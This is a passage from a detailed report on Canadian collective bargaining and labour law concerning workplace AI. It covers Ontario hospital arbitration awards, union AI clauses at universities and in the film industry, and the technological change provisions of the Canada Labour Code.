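4. how the employees' terms and work compare with those of similar employees in the public and private sectors;
5. the employer's ability to attract and keep qualified staff.

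Most of these criteria concern money, and a notice clause costs little compared with a raise. Only the fourth bears directly on an AI clause, because it lets the board consider what other workers have. A union could try to use the fifth by arguing that technologists leave hospitals that constantly track them, but it would need evidence.

Arbitrators have added their own principles, which usually matter more to a new clause. Price, Abbink and Christen (2025) explained most of them in *The Participating Hospitals and Ontario Nurses' Association*, while settling terms for about 62,000 nurses and other professionals at 127 hospitals. The Ontario Nurses' Association (ONA) is the nurses' union.

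The most important principle is replication. The board tries to write the agreement that the parties would have reached if they had been free to strike or lock out. It can't observe that agreement, so it looks for evidence, mainly in what similar employers and unions have agreed to and in the parties' own past settlements.

Demonstrated need follows from the same idea. Price and colleagues defined it as a real and significant practical problem that requires a change to the agreement. They reasoned that nobody would go on strike, or lock employees out, to fix a minor or hypothetical problem.

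Under the principle of total compensation, boards look at the cost of the whole package, because parties who bargain freely don't settle each money item separately. Gradualism means boards prefer small changes to large ones.

### What counts as a need

ONA's main request in 2025 was for minimum numbers of registered nurses in 18 kinds of hospital unit, including one nurse for every four patients on adult medical and surgical wards. A hospital that fell short would have had to pause non-urgent care. Linda Aiken, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, testified for ONA that minimum ratios reduce nurse burnout and patient deaths.

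The board refused the union's proposed ratios. A union has to show both that a problem exists and that its proposal is needed to solve it, and the board saw no evidence that these particular ratios were necessary. It did not decide whether the hospitals had too few nurses. The agreement already contained a process for workload complaints and a duty to meet every year to discuss how many registered nurses each hospital needed, but nobody had given the board evidence of how those meetings had gone.

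ONA also wanted to stop hospitals from assigning registered nurses' work to practical nurses in other unions' bargaining units. An arbitrator had called a similar proposal "an extraordinary breakthrough" in 2021, and Price and colleagues agreed. They treated staff mix as a fundamental management right that hospitals would not readily give up. There was also little evidence of harm, since ONA's members still worked about 70% of nursing hours and registered nurse positions had grown by almost 10% during the previous agreement. CUPE's proposed staffing floors would probably meet the same objection at a hospital.

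But the board did rewrite a clause that an earlier board had awarded in 1981. Under that clause, nurses spent up to 15 unpaid minutes after each shift briefing the colleagues who took over their patients. The hospitals argued that changing it would be an expensive breakthrough with no demonstrated need. The board replied that people expect to be paid for time they work, and that practical nurses represented by CUPE were already entitled to pay for the same task. It awarded the rate for the shift just worked instead of the overtime rate that ONA wanted.

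A board can change existing language and narrow a proposal that asks for too much. It is more willing to do so when comparable workers already have the benefit, but that is the weakest point in a union's case for an AI clause.

### The nursing-home award of 18 August 2026

The day after OPSEU's award, a board chaired by William Kaplan issued an award for more than 4,000 ONA members at 210 nursing homes. AI was not among the issues, but *The Participating Nursing Homes and ONA* (Kaplan, Kleiner and Abbink, 2026) recorded an unusually direct argument about what replication means.

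ONA wanted "Hospital Parity", meaning the same wages as hospital nurses. It pointed out that nurses in municipal nursing homes already earned those wages, with the same qualifications and for the same work under the same legislation. In 2021 Ontario's Court of Appeal had accepted the municipal homes as the right comparison for pay equity. The wage gap for registered nurses had narrowed from 14.7% in 2000 to 5.66%, so ONA argued that closing it would complete a trend and would not be a breakthrough. The union also said that past arbitration awards had distorted the results of free bargaining.

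The homes first pointed to the parties' bargaining history, in which ONA had repeatedly sought parity over 16 joint rounds and never obtained it. Three of the last four rounds had ended in voluntary agreements, all without parity. The homes put the cost of ONA's proposals at 28.3% over two years and called them a list of breakthroughs that free bargaining would never have produced.

Kaplan sided with the homes on parity. He considered the parties' voluntary settlements the best evidence of what they would agree to, and those settlements had never included parity. He also found the comparison with municipal homes weak because cities subsidise theirs. Toronto alone had added about $82 million to its long-term care budget in 2025, on top of provincial funds. He awarded raises of 2.25% and 2%. Both nominees dissented from the chair's award, one finding it too generous and the other not generous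 enough.

The employers also faced a high bar. They wanted to delete minimum staffing and job-protection provisions from the agreement and said they would have endured a long strike to get changes in this area, but Kaplan refused. A union that gets an AI clause into an agreement could expect similar protection if the employer later asks a board to remove it.

ONA also asked for a system to warn staff at the point of care about residents who might become violent. Its nominee, Philip Abbink, cited a nurse's sworn account of assaults that such warnings could have prevented or reduced. The board sent the issue back to the homes' health and safety committees, which could already deal with it under the agreement. It told the parties to exchange all relevant information, take preventive measures and monitor the results, so that a future board would have data if the union raised the issue again.

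That is close to what happened to OPSEU's AI proposal, at least in the first step. The board believed the parties should use their existing wording before asking for more.

### The OPSEU award of 17 August 2026

OPSEU's dispute was with the participating hospitals, represented by the Ontario Hospital Association. The award, published in the legal database CanLII as 2026 CanLII 87471, covers 14,000 allied and paramedical employees in 65 bargaining units at 57 hospitals. The agreement runs from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2027. Colin Johnston chaired the three-member board.

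According to Canadian HR Reporter, AI was one of about 20 issues besides wages that OPSEU brought to the board. The award listed it under "technological change – artificial intelligence". OPSEU wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI.

The board saw no need to change Article 12, the existing technological change article, because its wording was already broad enough to cover changes related to AI. The board also reportedly found that notice would be onerous, because AI is widespread in hospital equipment and often belongs to outside companies that keep its workings confidential.

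Canadian HR Reporter presented the ruling as a sign of employer resistance. The hospitals had clearly not agreed to the proposal, since the board had to rule on it. But the reported reasons are the board's, and they don't show how strongly the hospitals objected or why. A hospital might oppose a duty that binds all 57 employers and still be willing to tell its own staff about a new system.

The board had to decide whether to impose this clause in this agreement. It did not rule that hospitals should keep their use of AI secret from the union. With about 20 non-wage issues in dispute, OPSEU would have had some difficulty showing that its members would have gone on strike over AI notice in particular.

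### Whether the existing article gives OPSEU a usable right

OPSEU can cite the board's first reason, that Article 12 is broad enough, if a hospital later claims that an AI program is not a technological change. The board's view does not bind a grievance arbitrator, but a hospital would look inconsistent if it relied on the ruling in bargaining and argued the opposite in a grievance.

It doesn't change the conditions that limit Article 12, which still requires notice only of changes that the hospital has decided on and that significantly affect employees' status. If a hospital used AI to time technologists' scans, the article would cover the technology but probably wouldn't entitle the union to notice.

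The board's decision is defensible because demonstrated need requires an actual problem, and a union that merely lacks information may not have one yet. If hospitals had introduced AI without notice and employees had suffered, OPSEU could have given examples. Without examples, a board that follows the usual principles has good reason to leave the article unchanged.

Members can't report software they don't know about, so a hospital that introduces it without notice also makes it harder to prove that notice is needed.

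OPSEU can partly get around this by using Article 12 more aggressively. Its locals could ask about AI at labour-management meetings, record the hospitals' answers, and compare them with what members later discover. They could also file a grievance when a hospital introduces AI without notice.

Even a lost grievance could help a union win a new clause. Kaplan and colleagues awarded pay for nursing-home staff who have to isolate because of a communicable disease, partly because earlier rulings had found that sick leave did not cover them. If an arbitrator dismissed an AI grievance because nobody's status had changed, OPSEU could use that ruling to show the next board what Article 12 fails to cover, which would be much stronger evidence than a general warning about AI.

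There may be time for this. The last agreement expired in March 2025 and the hearings took place a year later. If the next round moves at the same speed, OPSEU would not have to present its evidence until the spring of 2028.

### Whether a narrower clause would avoid the burden

The board's second reason is stronger against the proposal as reported, because many everyday products now include AI. Each of the 57 hospitals would have to check its equipment and software, and keep checking as suppliers added features.

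Secrecy is a separate, smaller problem. The hospital doesn't need to know how a program works to report that it has bought one, what it will use it for and which employees will work with it. Confidentiality would matter more if the union asked for technical details, such as the data the supplier used to train the system. Because a supplier may add features without telling the hospital, a clause could require notice only of what the hospital knows or could reasonably find out.

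A narrower trigger would therefore answer much of the board's objection, but it could revive the objection that Article 12 already covers the proposal. A hospital can make that argument more easily the closer a proposal comes to layoffs and demotions.

| When the hospital must give notice | Does Article 12 already require it? | Burden on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever it expects to use AI | Only for the uses that significantly change employees' status | Heavy |
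| When AI will change duties or workload, or will schedule, measure or help discipline staff | Often not | Moderate |
| When AI will lead to layoffs or demotions | Yes, once the hospital has decided, as far as is practicable | Light |

The middle version has the best chance. It would cover the program that times technologists, which Article 12 probably misses, and leave out the spell checker. Hospitals could still object that they can't always predict whether a tool will change someone's workload. But they make similar predictions when they buy equipment to save time. A hospital that expects a product to save 20 minutes a shift already has some idea whose work will change.

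OPSEU could also have asked the board to award something narrower than its main proposal, as the nurses' board did with paid handovers. Boards don't always agree to this. Price and colleagues refused to order ONA's staffing ratios with the method of enforcement left to the parties. A union is safer if it drafts the narrow version itself and explains which employees it would help.

### Whether replication works against new clauses

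A board that looks to other agreements for evidence will find little on AI in Ontario hospitals. *Technological changes in the era of digitalization* (2023), a study of collective agreements for office workers in Canadian health care and manufacturing, found that provisions on technological change had remained stable for two decades. Employers' duties ranged from none to strict, so some agreements have stronger wording than Article 12. But the study gives a board little reason to think that free bargaining has produced new wording as technology changes.

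The British Columbia union official who told Phan Nay that employers would not bargain over AI said unions had heard the same argument in negotiations for health-care workers, teachers and longshore workers. If employers refuse AI clauses in bargaining, arbitration boards have few agreements to compare. If boards then reject the clauses for that reason, employers have less reason to negotiate. Film workers in British Columbia have had AI protections for years, but a hospital could argue that film sets have little in common with laboratories.

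Under replication, a board tries to award what these parties would have agreed to, which doesn't formally require a precedent. A union could instead present evidence of its members' priorities and the low cost of a clause. In a negotiated settlement, the hospitals might have accepted a modest duty to give notice because it was cheaper than another quarter of a percentage point on wages. A board can miss that kind of trade if it considers the clause on its own and asks whether the union would have gone on strike for it.

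The employers' best argument is that boards have to be cautious because they know less than the parties. Mondaq's *Precedent setting Ontario school boards release first interest arbitration awards* describes how arbitrator Goodfellow applied this idea to schools. He held that uncertainty about a proposal's merits is a reason to keep the existing terms, and that some changes that cut deeply into management's right to direct the workforce may be better left to bargaining. An AI clause can raise both concerns. But returning to bargaining helps hospital employees less, because they cannot strike if the hospital refuses again.

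Still, new clauses do spread. Kaplan and colleagues described isolation pay as a norm in the health sector that had developed through bargaining and arbitration. In 2026 a board added an article on domestic violence to the agreement for 16,000 clerical and service staff represented by SEIU Healthcare at 32 hospitals, according to *32 Hospitals, 16,000 Employees*, a summary by Mathews Dinsdale, a law firm that advises employers. Neither change limited how hospitals use equipment, so an AI clause may take longer to spread.

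OPSEU's members outside hospitals might help it win an AI clause for those inside. When Price and colleagues set the nurses' raise for 2026, they relied partly on settlements that other public-sector unions had won after strikes, including OPSEU's at the LCBO. The current LCBO and hospital agreements both expire on 31 March 2027, and LCBO workers can strike. If they won an AI notice clause in 2027, OPSEU could present it to the next hospital board as evidence of what free bargaining produces. The hospitals would reply that liquor stores have no diagnostic equipment, but that objection would be weaker against a clause about scheduling or monitoring, which both employers could do with similar software.

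A law on AI would be weaker evidence than a negotiated clause. In the nurses' case, the hospitals argued that staffing ratios in other places came from government policy, so a board could not treat them as bargaining results to replicate. Hospitals could make the same argument if another province passed a law requiring employers to give notice of AI.

The August ruling is now part of the parties' bargaining history. Boards sometimes expect a union to pursue a demand over several rounds before they grant it, as Abbink noted in his dissent in the nursing-home case. But in the same case, the homes argued that ONA's decades of unsuccessful requests for parity proved that free bargaining would not produce it. OPSEU would do better to return with a narrower clause and new evidence than to repeat the proposal it lost.

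### Other Ontario awards

Other recent hospital awards offer little guidance on AI. Mathews Dinsdale's *HLDAA Interest Arbitration* (2026) summarises eight hospital decisions issued between March and June 2026, and none of the summaries mentions AI. The disputes were mainly about wages, premiums, benefits and scheduling.

A board can also refuse a proposal without discussing it. Kaplan and colleagues stated that they were dismissing any proposal they had not specifically addressed, which is common practice when a union brings a long list. An AI proposal could be dismissed this way and not appear in a summary, so other unions may have tried even though no other rulings have been reported.

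Five of the eight decisions came from boards that Johnston chaired, all on local issues between ONA and individual hospitals. They suggest that he will change an agreement when a party points to a specific problem or a common standard. At London Health Sciences Centre, his board limited a weekend premium for nurses who swap shifts because the hospital had shown a genuine need to deal with rising costs. At West Nipissing General Hospital, his board awarded wording consistent with other northern hospitals. As far as the reported reasons show, OPSEU had neither a specific problem nor a common standard to support a general AI notice.

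CUPE also raised AI with the hospitals, but it reached a settlement without needing a ruling. When central talks began in September 2025, CUPE's *Union begins hospital contract talks for 45,000 Ontario hospital workers today* called on hospitals to be fully transparent about technological change and to consult the union meaningfully before adopting any. By 8 December, OCHU-CUPE's *Hospital & long-term care cuts as funding slashed* (2025) reported that members had ratified a new three-year contract. CUPE's next chance to change the central agreement will come later than OPSEU's.

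### The dispute over compulsory arbitration

After the nursing-home award, the Ontario Nurses' Association (2026) said that the system was broken and that Ontario should scrap the legislation. It had also rejected the hospital award a year earlier. Pique Newsmagazine's *Ontario hospital nurses awarded 5.25 per cent in raises*, a Canadian Press story, reported that the union found the contract disappointing because it lacked minimum staffing levels. "We wholly reject this decision," the union said in its own release, adding that a record number of members had taken part in collective action during the talks.

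The union's broader argument is that nurses, without the right to strike, depend on a board's estimate of what a strike would have achieved. In the hospital case, ONA proposed relying on more direct evidence. Nurses in Alberta and British Columbia can strike as long as enough of them stay at work to protect patients, so the union said their contracts best showed what free bargaining produces. Price and colleagues instead found that other professionals in Ontario's hospitals, who can't strike either, were the most relevant comparison.

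Abbink said that arbitration awards since the early 1990s had widened the pay gap between nursing homes and municipal homes by 5.8%, while voluntary settlements had narrowed it by 9.5%. If that is right, a board that relies on the parties' whole history is partly copying earlier boards' decisions. Kaplan did not accept that the figures showed a trend toward parity, noting that the gap had grown in some rounds and shrunk in others, and that the parties had never agreed to close it.

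ONA is also challenging HLDAA in court as unconstitutional. The main precedent is *Saskatchewan Federation of Labour v Saskatchewan*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2015 that the Charter protects the right to strike. A government can restrict that right to keep essential services running, but it must offer workers a meaningful alternative. ONA's complaints about arbitration therefore matter legally as well as politically, because a court would have to consider whether arbitration under HLDAA is an adequate substitute for a strike.

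In reply, the nursing homes suggested at their June hearing that ONA might have brought so many ambitious demands to support its court case. They also stressed that the parties had settled most of their recent rounds by themselves. Their nominee, Irv Kleiner, thought the board had given the union more than it could have won by striking. He would have set the second-year raise at 1.5% instead of 2%.

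The wage results lend some support to the employers. For 2026, hospital nurses received the same 2.25% that workers at the LCBO and the provincial workers' compensation board had obtained after strikes. For 2025, the nurses received 3%, slightly more than the 2.75% those workers got, and they did not lose any pay to a strike. ONA's complaint is stronger for demands such as staffing ratios and AI clauses. A board can copy a percentage from another settlement, but it has much less to guide it when few comparable employers have agreed to a clause.

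## AI clauses that other unions have won or been refused

An arbitration board that tries to reproduce the result of free bargaining needs other agreements for comparison. A few employers, mainly in universities and the film industry, have now accepted clauses on AI, and others have refused them. Most of the accepted clauses require the employer to discuss AI or keep a person involved in certain decisions. Very few can stop an employer from using an AI system.

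### University of Toronto staff

The main Ontario result so far came in September 2026 at the University of Toronto. Local 1998 of the United Steelworkers (USW) represents more than 6,100 staff there, including academic advisors, program coordinators, IT workers and lab assistants. These employees can strike, and 96% of those who voted supported a strike, according to Tsekouras (2026), in *Tentative agreement reached with U of T workers*. The two sides had a tentative deal by 8 September, and members have since ratified it. The agreement runs to 30 June 2029.

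*The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) traces the breakdown in talks to the university's plan to save $20 million in next year's budget by not replacing employees who leave. AI was only part of the dispute, but how to deal with it became more central as the summer went on.

The new contract has more job protections and a "letter of intent" on AI, which Wexler describes as among the first in Canada. The letter recognises a need to:

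- protect employees' data;
- have human judgment review employment decisions;
- make AI training available to employees;
- monitor how AI affects administrative work.

The university did not agree to any outright protection against AI agents or chatbots.

An arbitrator can generally enforce a letter that forms part of a collective agreement, but only the commitments it states. If the letter says that a person "will review" employment decisions, an advisor who loses a promotion because of a software ranking can file a grievance and ask who reviewed it. If the letter only says that the parties recognise the importance of human review, the university is obliged to do much less.

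The letter is weakest on the issue that caused the breakdown. If three program coordinators retired and a chatbot began answering the routine questions they used to handle, the letter would at most require the university to monitor the effect. The university could still leave the positions empty unless another job protection in the contract prevented it.

Feyisama Adara, a member of the union's bargaining team, called the letter "a huge win" and expects the issue to return in later rounds. OPSEU could show the letter to the next hospital board as an example of what an Ontario public-sector employer accepted from workers who were free to strike. The hospitals would probably reply that the letter lacks the general duty to give notice that OPSEU asked for.

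### Teaching assistants and professors in Ontario

CUPE 3903 represents teaching assistants, contract faculty and graduate assistants at York University in Toronto. It has been bargaining since 6 July 2026, and some of its proposals deal with AI tools such as the university's YU Aura. Janelle Hanna, a member of the bargaining team, said these tools can give wrong answers, which create extra work for teaching assistants and contract faculty (Alam, 2026, *CUPE 3903 advances bargaining stage*).

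The university offered a joint committee that could discuss AI policies but not meaningfully enforce anything, according to Alam's report. Hanna said members needed "real article language" in the agreement. Under the university's offer, a teaching assistant who spent two hours correcting a chatbot's mistakes could have the problem raised at a meeting, but she would need a workload clause to claim pay for that time.

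York University's *CUPE 3903 Collective Bargaining*, the employer's updates page, gives a more optimistic account. It reported progress in October on proposals about AI and about health and safety, but gave no details. The union had applied for conciliation on 25 September. In early November, Alam reported that conciliation would probably last several months before the union considered a strike vote, so York made its offer before any real strike deadline and may improve it.

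CUPE locals at the University of Toronto are at an earlier stage. Three of them spent a day in March with USW Local 1998 studying surveillance, job replacement, bias and other effects of AI on workers, according to a CUPE bulletin (2026). Four locals are now coordinating their talks for more than 12,000 workers, including librarians' support staff, caretakers, teaching assistants and childcare workers.

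The University of Toronto locals' AI proposal is meant to protect privacy and job security. *University of Toronto workers are bargaining together for a better deal* (García Contreras, 2026), a socialist magazine article that relies on union sources, reports that the university had not responded to the proposal as of 2 December, when most of the units had been negotiating for less than two months. The university has also turned down the locals' request for a shared table. A CUPE 3902 officer said it seemed to prefer "having the same conversation 11 times."

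The locals say the university sets a wage increase with one union and then applies it to the others. If it did the same with AI, it could offer CUPE the Steelworkers' letter. That letter would suit caretakers and library workers better than instructors. Its promise to monitor administrative work would not help the CUPE members who object that AI systems are being trained on their course notes without their consent, or those who fear for their jobs because the university is introducing chatbots as virtual teaching assistants.

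The professors' union at the University of Ottawa has made similar demands, proposing AI safeguards to protect members' rights, academic freedom and working conditions (APUO, 2026). Unlike most public employees, professors can argue that their academic freedom to choose how they teach includes the freedom not to use AI.

### The film workers' agreement in British Columbia

Film crews in British Columbia have had more detailed wording on AI since 1 April 2025. BCCFU's *Master Agreement* (2025) covers three unions that bargain together as the British Columbia and Yukon Council of Film Unions (BCCFU). One of them, Local 891 of the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), has about 10,000 members. The agreement follows BCCFU's *General Memorandum of Agreement of April 1, 2025* (2025), which is dated 29 January 2025.

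The BC unions could draw on existing wording. Phan Nay reported that the 2023 Hollywood strikes led to AI protections for several groups of film workers. The Los Angeles Times article *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024) described AI terms in a three-year agreement for some 50,000 crew members, mostly around Los Angeles. Many of the same studios produce films in British Columbia through Canadian affiliates, so they had already accepted the idea of AI protections.

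Article 17 of the BC agreement defines AI, machine learning, generative AI and deep learning. The definitions of generative AI and deep learning apply to any technology that fits them, whatever its name. The article then confirms that employers may use new technology, including for creative work, and may require employees to use it. In return, it gives employees these protections:

- **Prompts.** An employer cannot make an employee write prompts in a way that displaces anyone covered by the agreement.
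- **Consultation.** An employee who has to use AI can ask the employer to discuss that decision, if the production schedule leaves time.
- **Legal claims.** The employer pays for the defence and any liability if someone sues over an employee's use of AI at work. The employee loses this protection by being grossly negligent, breaking the employer's AI policies or failing to disclose the use of AI.
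- **Scanning.** An employer needs an employee's separate written consent to scan their face or voice for use in a film, and cannot make consent a condition of the job.

Senior executives must also meet the unions twice a year to discuss current and intended uses of AI. The council can ask for separate meetings with each company, also twice a year, but it can send no more than eight representatives, who must sign confidentiality agreements. A union officer might therefore learn about a planned system but be unable to warn the members it will affect.

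Phan Nay's report described the consultation right more generously than the article does, as a duty to consult the union before a workplace AI tool is deployed. The article gives the right to the individual employee, who has to request consultation. An assistant editor on a short contract may be reluctant to question a producer who could hire her again, so the union would probably use the right more often than individual employees would.

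The unions can take a breach of Article 17 to arbitration, but the arbitrator cannot issue an injunction or "prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System", and the usual remedy would be money.

Suppose an employer tells a storyboard artist to generate drawings with prompts, then lays off two colleagues who used to draw them by hand. An arbitrator could order the employer to pay the colleagues' lost wages but could not order it to stop using the software. If a producer outside the bargaining unit typed the prompts instead, this protection would not apply. The protection will also matter less as AI systems need fewer instructions from people.

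An older clause might help the two artists more. IATSE 891's part of the agreement forbids employers to alter jobs, or move job functions from one classification to another, without the union's written consent. The clause does not mention AI, but the union could argue that it still applies because Article 17 leaves existing rights alone except where it explicitly says otherwise. The producer would answer that Article 17 explicitly allows new technology.

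IATSE Local 849's *Standard Agreement* (2026), which covers film crews in Nova Scotia, New Brunswick and Prince Edward Island, includes a schedule on AI.

### Is AI too new to bargain over?

Outside film, BC employers have refused more modest proposals. The faculty and staff association at the British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT), which has 1,800 members, began bargaining in October 2025 with three requests, according to Phan Nay. It wanted to:

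1. add AI to the existing technological change language, with principles to prevent harm to employees;
2. create a joint committee on AI;
3. make BCIT disclose AI tools that watch or track employees, and have a person review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI.

BCIT accepted none of the union's proposed AI clauses. Chris Hudson, the vice-president responsible for employee relations, said the pace of change made it impractical for the two sides to agree on wording. He added that BCIT already had an AI council of managers at several levels to oversee responsible use. The union ratified a contract without the clauses in May 2026. Its president, Colin Jones, was not persuaded by the employer's reasons, but he said AI had not been a top priority and the union did not want to delay a settlement over it.

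The BC Teachers' Federation asked only for a committee. Lena Palermo, who represents the federation on the BC Federation of Labour's AI committee, said the employer would not even discuss it. The teachers now want provincewide guidelines, which would not depend on each round of bargaining.

Employers could make a fuller case than they have in public for handling AI through internal policy instead of the collective agreement. An agreement usually lasts for years, and an employer cannot change it partway through without the union's consent. A definition of AI that seems sensible today might soon cover every program on a school's computers, or miss the system that matters most. The two sides would then pay lawyers to argue over what they had meant. The problem could outlast the agreement, because a union rarely gives up a protection for nothing and arbitrators may refuse to remove it, as Ontario's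 nursing homes found in August. An internal policy avoids these problems because the employer can correct it in a week.

A clause that named approved products, or set staffing by what current software cannot do, would soon be out of date, which is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a contract. The *Digital Bargaining Report* (2026) from QUFA, the faculty union at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, similarly advises against writing specific technologies into the agreement, because the meaning of "AI" has changed over 70 years and will probably change again.

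QUFA would instead write rules for processes that many technologies share, such as how an employer collects, uses, stores and disposes of data. It also wants people to make decisions about evaluation, promotion and discipline after reading the evidence themselves, without relying on an AI summary. That rule would still apply if the university changed its software. The report is preparation for bargaining, so the approach has yet to be tested in negotiations with Queen's. QUFA removed its suggested contract wording from the public version for strategic reasons.

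BCIT's objection has some force against its union's proposal to add AI to the technological change article, because the parties would have to decide what counts as AI. It has little force against the union's proposal for human review of a dismissal, and almost none against its proposal for a committee. If nobody can predict what AI will do in two years, a committee that meets regularly is one of the few arrangements that can adapt.

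A manager could still prefer to keep such a committee outside the contract, where the employer can change its membership or close it. Wanting that control is legitimate in bargaining, but it is unrelated to AI being new.

Crystal Braunwarth, co-chair of the federation's AI committee and an IATSE 891 representative, cites the film agreement as proof that the two sides can write workable language. She says it still holds up but "definitely needs a revamp." Employers can fairly point out that it has held up partly because it restricts so little. Still, it disproves the claim that AI can't be defined well enough for a contract, because the film companies agreed on definitions. They dealt with their uncertainty by keeping the right to adopt new systems.

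Ontario's universities have not resisted AI safeguards as firmly as BCIT has. Toronto signed a letter and York offered a committee. Wexler notes, however, that Canadian employers in general have resisted such safeguards on much the same grounds as BCIT.

### Harvard's memorandum and an Illinois job guarantee

An agreement on AI can give a union little. In the United States, Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* records that the union proposed language on AI and the university rejected it. Under the memo, the university may "implement and utilize AI in its sole discretion". The union may raise concerns at a joint union-management committee, and it will withdraw its proposal.

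The text names no union and is unsigned. It closely follows Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is marked as the university's August 2025 version, so it is safer to read the text as the employer's offer than as terms a union accepted.

In the memorandum, Harvard also promises to bargain over the effects of AI on working conditions, but only "to the extent required by the National Labor Relations Act", the main US statute on private-sector unions. Under that law, an employer that is free to make a decision may still have to negotiate about its consequences, such as severance or retraining. Harvard would have this duty even without the memorandum, so the union mainly gains a designated forum for discussion.

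An Ontario union with no AI clause can argue that a new monitoring system is an unreasonable use of management rights. If it had signed a clause giving the employer "sole discretion" over AI, the employer would cite those words in reply. A union with a decent argument under its existing agreement might therefore be better off with no AI clause than with this one.

Eastern Illinois University went much further in a 2026 memorandum with the University Professionals of Illinois. The university promised not to eliminate union positions through layoffs or reduce anyone's appointment level as a direct result of using generative AI, according to a list of contract gains published by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026). For example, it could not use a grading tool to justify cutting a full-time instructor to half-time.

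The words "direct result" would require the union to prove what caused a layoff, and the university could blame falling enrolment. The promise also would not have stopped the University of Toronto's plan to leave vacancies unfilled.

### What the unions can enforce

| Employer and union | Date and status | Workers covered | Text in brief | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Toronto, USW 1998 | September 2026, agreed | More than 6,100 staff | Letter on data protection, human review, training and monitoring of AI's effects | Grievance, if the letter's wording creates duties |
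| York University, CUPE 3903 | Autumn 2026, employer's offer | Teaching assistants, contract faculty, graduate assistants | Joint committee to discuss AI policies | The committee could not enforce its views |
| BC film producers, IATSE 891 and two other unions | April 2025, in force | Film crews, including about 10,000 IATSE 891 members | Limits on prompts that displace employees, consent to scanning, protection from legal claims | Arbitration, but no order restricting AI |
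| BCIT, faculty and staff association | May 2026, settled without it | 1,800 members | AI in technological change language, a committee, disclosure of tracking, human review | None |
| Harvard University, union not named | Undated, unsigned text | Not stated | Discussion, with AI use at the university's sole discretion | Bargaining over effects where US law requires it |
| Eastern Illinois University, University Professionals of Illinois | 2026, agreed | Employees the union represents | No layoffs directly caused by generative AI | Not stated in AFT's list |

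York's offer and Harvard's text provide for discussion only. A union could file a grievance if the employer refused to hold a promised meeting, but not because it disliked what the employer decided afterwards.

None of the agreed AI terms, as published or reported, requires notice every time an employer expects to use AI. The closest is the film companies' duty to discuss their intended uses twice a year, but a company could start using a tool between meetings. The BC film agreement also has a separate article on notice of technological change, much as OPSEU's hospital agreement does. These settlements would therefore give a hospital union little support if it again asked an arbitration board for notice of all AI. They would better support a request for human review of employment decisions, which the University of Toronto letter addresses.

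The film workers' right to refuse scanning is the firmest limit on AI use, because the employer must first get the employee's consent. Still, an employee whose voice had been copied might only be able to claim money, because of the ban on orders restricting AI. The Illinois memorandum is the only job guarantee in the table specific to AI.

These cases cannot show how often unions succeed. Unions publicise their gains, and AFT lists the Illinois wording under "Recent Contract Wins". Proposals that a union drops late in bargaining usually leave no public record. BCIT's refusal is known because both sides spoke to a reporter.

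The table also draws heavily on universities and film, and it includes no Ontario ministry, city or school board. Instructors can appeal to academic freedom, and film crews benefited from strikes in Hollywood, so a city clerk with the same worries may find it harder to win similar clauses. The agreements are too recent to show how arbitrators will interpret them. The table omits employers that tell their unions about new software without a clause requiring it.

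## What labour law requires now, and the changes unions want

Unions put so much effort into contract wording because Ontario's labour law gives them no rule on technological change to fall back on.

Ontario's *Labour Relations Act, 1995* covers subjects such as strikes, union votes and arbitration, but it has no section on technological change. One of its stated purposes is to recognize "the importance of workplace parties adapting to change", but this imposes no specific duty on employers. Blair (2025), in the prize-winning student essay *(Organized) work and Industry 4.0*, found that the word "technology" appeared four times in the Act, never in connection with changes at work, and that "automation" and "digital" did not appear.

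Some other Canadian laws cover technological change. British Columbia's *Public Service Labour Relations Act* (1996), which covers the province's own employees, has three sections on notice of technological change. In Saskatchewan, a union can seek to bargain over a "workplace adjustment plan" when an employer makes a technological or organizational change.

The most detailed rules are in the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985), which applies to federally regulated industries such as airlines, railways, banks, ports and communications. It therefore covers CUPE's airline members but not its hospital and city members in Ontario.

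### The federal rules, step by step

Under sections 51 to 55 of the Code, an employer makes a technological change only if it both introduces equipment or material of a different nature or kind from what it used before and changes how it operates as a direct result.

Replacing part of a bank's call centre with an AI system would probably meet this definition, as long as software counts as "equipment or material". An update to a program the bank already uses would be less likely to qualify, because the bank could say it was still the same kind of program.

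The employer must give notice only if the change is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a "significant number" of employees under the agreement. The Code lets the federal cabinet define that number by regulation.

The union must receive written notice at least 120 days before the change. The notice has to state:

- what the change is and when the employer plans to make it;
- roughly how many employees it will affect, and what kind of employees;
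- how it is likely to affect their working conditions or job security.

If the union asks, the employer must also explain its reasons, describe the change in detail and name the employees it will probably affect first.

The union then has 30 days to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board, the federal labour tribunal, for permission to reopen bargaining while the agreement is still in force. The board must be satisfied that the change is likely to affect a significant number of employees "substantially and adversely", which is a stricter test than the one for notice. If the board agrees, the union can seek new or revised terms on working conditions and job security.

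Once the union applies, the employer must wait for the board's decision. If the board refuses permission, the employer can go ahead. If the board grants it, the employer must wait until the two sides reach an agreement or complete the main steps the Code requires before a strike or lock-out. The union can bargain during the wait, but it has no permanent veto.

A railway that wants AI software to take over most of its dispatch clerks' work on 1 September must notify the union by 4 May, and the union must apply to the board by 3 June. If the board grants the application in July, the railway will probably miss its September date unless it settles with the union quickly. An Ontario city with the same plan could start on 1 September even if the union objected, unless its collective agreement required otherwise.

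If a federal employer gives no notice, the union can complain within 30 days of when it learned, or should have learned, about the failure. The board can then halt the change for up to 120 days, reinstate employees who lost their positions and order the employer to repay their lost wages. If it finds that the employer should have given notice, it must also let the union reopen bargaining. The 30-day deadline could be a problem with software that members cannot see, since the employer may argue that the union should have noticed it months earlier.

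The notice and bargaining rules do not apply in three situations:

1. The employer gave proper notice before the parties signed their first agreement or, for a renewal, before the period for giving notice to bargain ended. The union can then raise the change in the regular negotiations.
2. The agreement has its own procedure for negotiating and finally settling the effects of technological change during its term.
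3. The agreement contains measures to help affected employees adjust and states that the federal rules do not apply.

The second and third exemptions let a union trade its legal rights for contract terms that suit its members better, but a weak union could get very little in return.

### What the federal rules have achieved

It is hard to tell how often unions have used these rules or how often they have won. Blair recommends the rules for Ontario but gives no figures on either, so his case is based more on the content of the rules than on their results.

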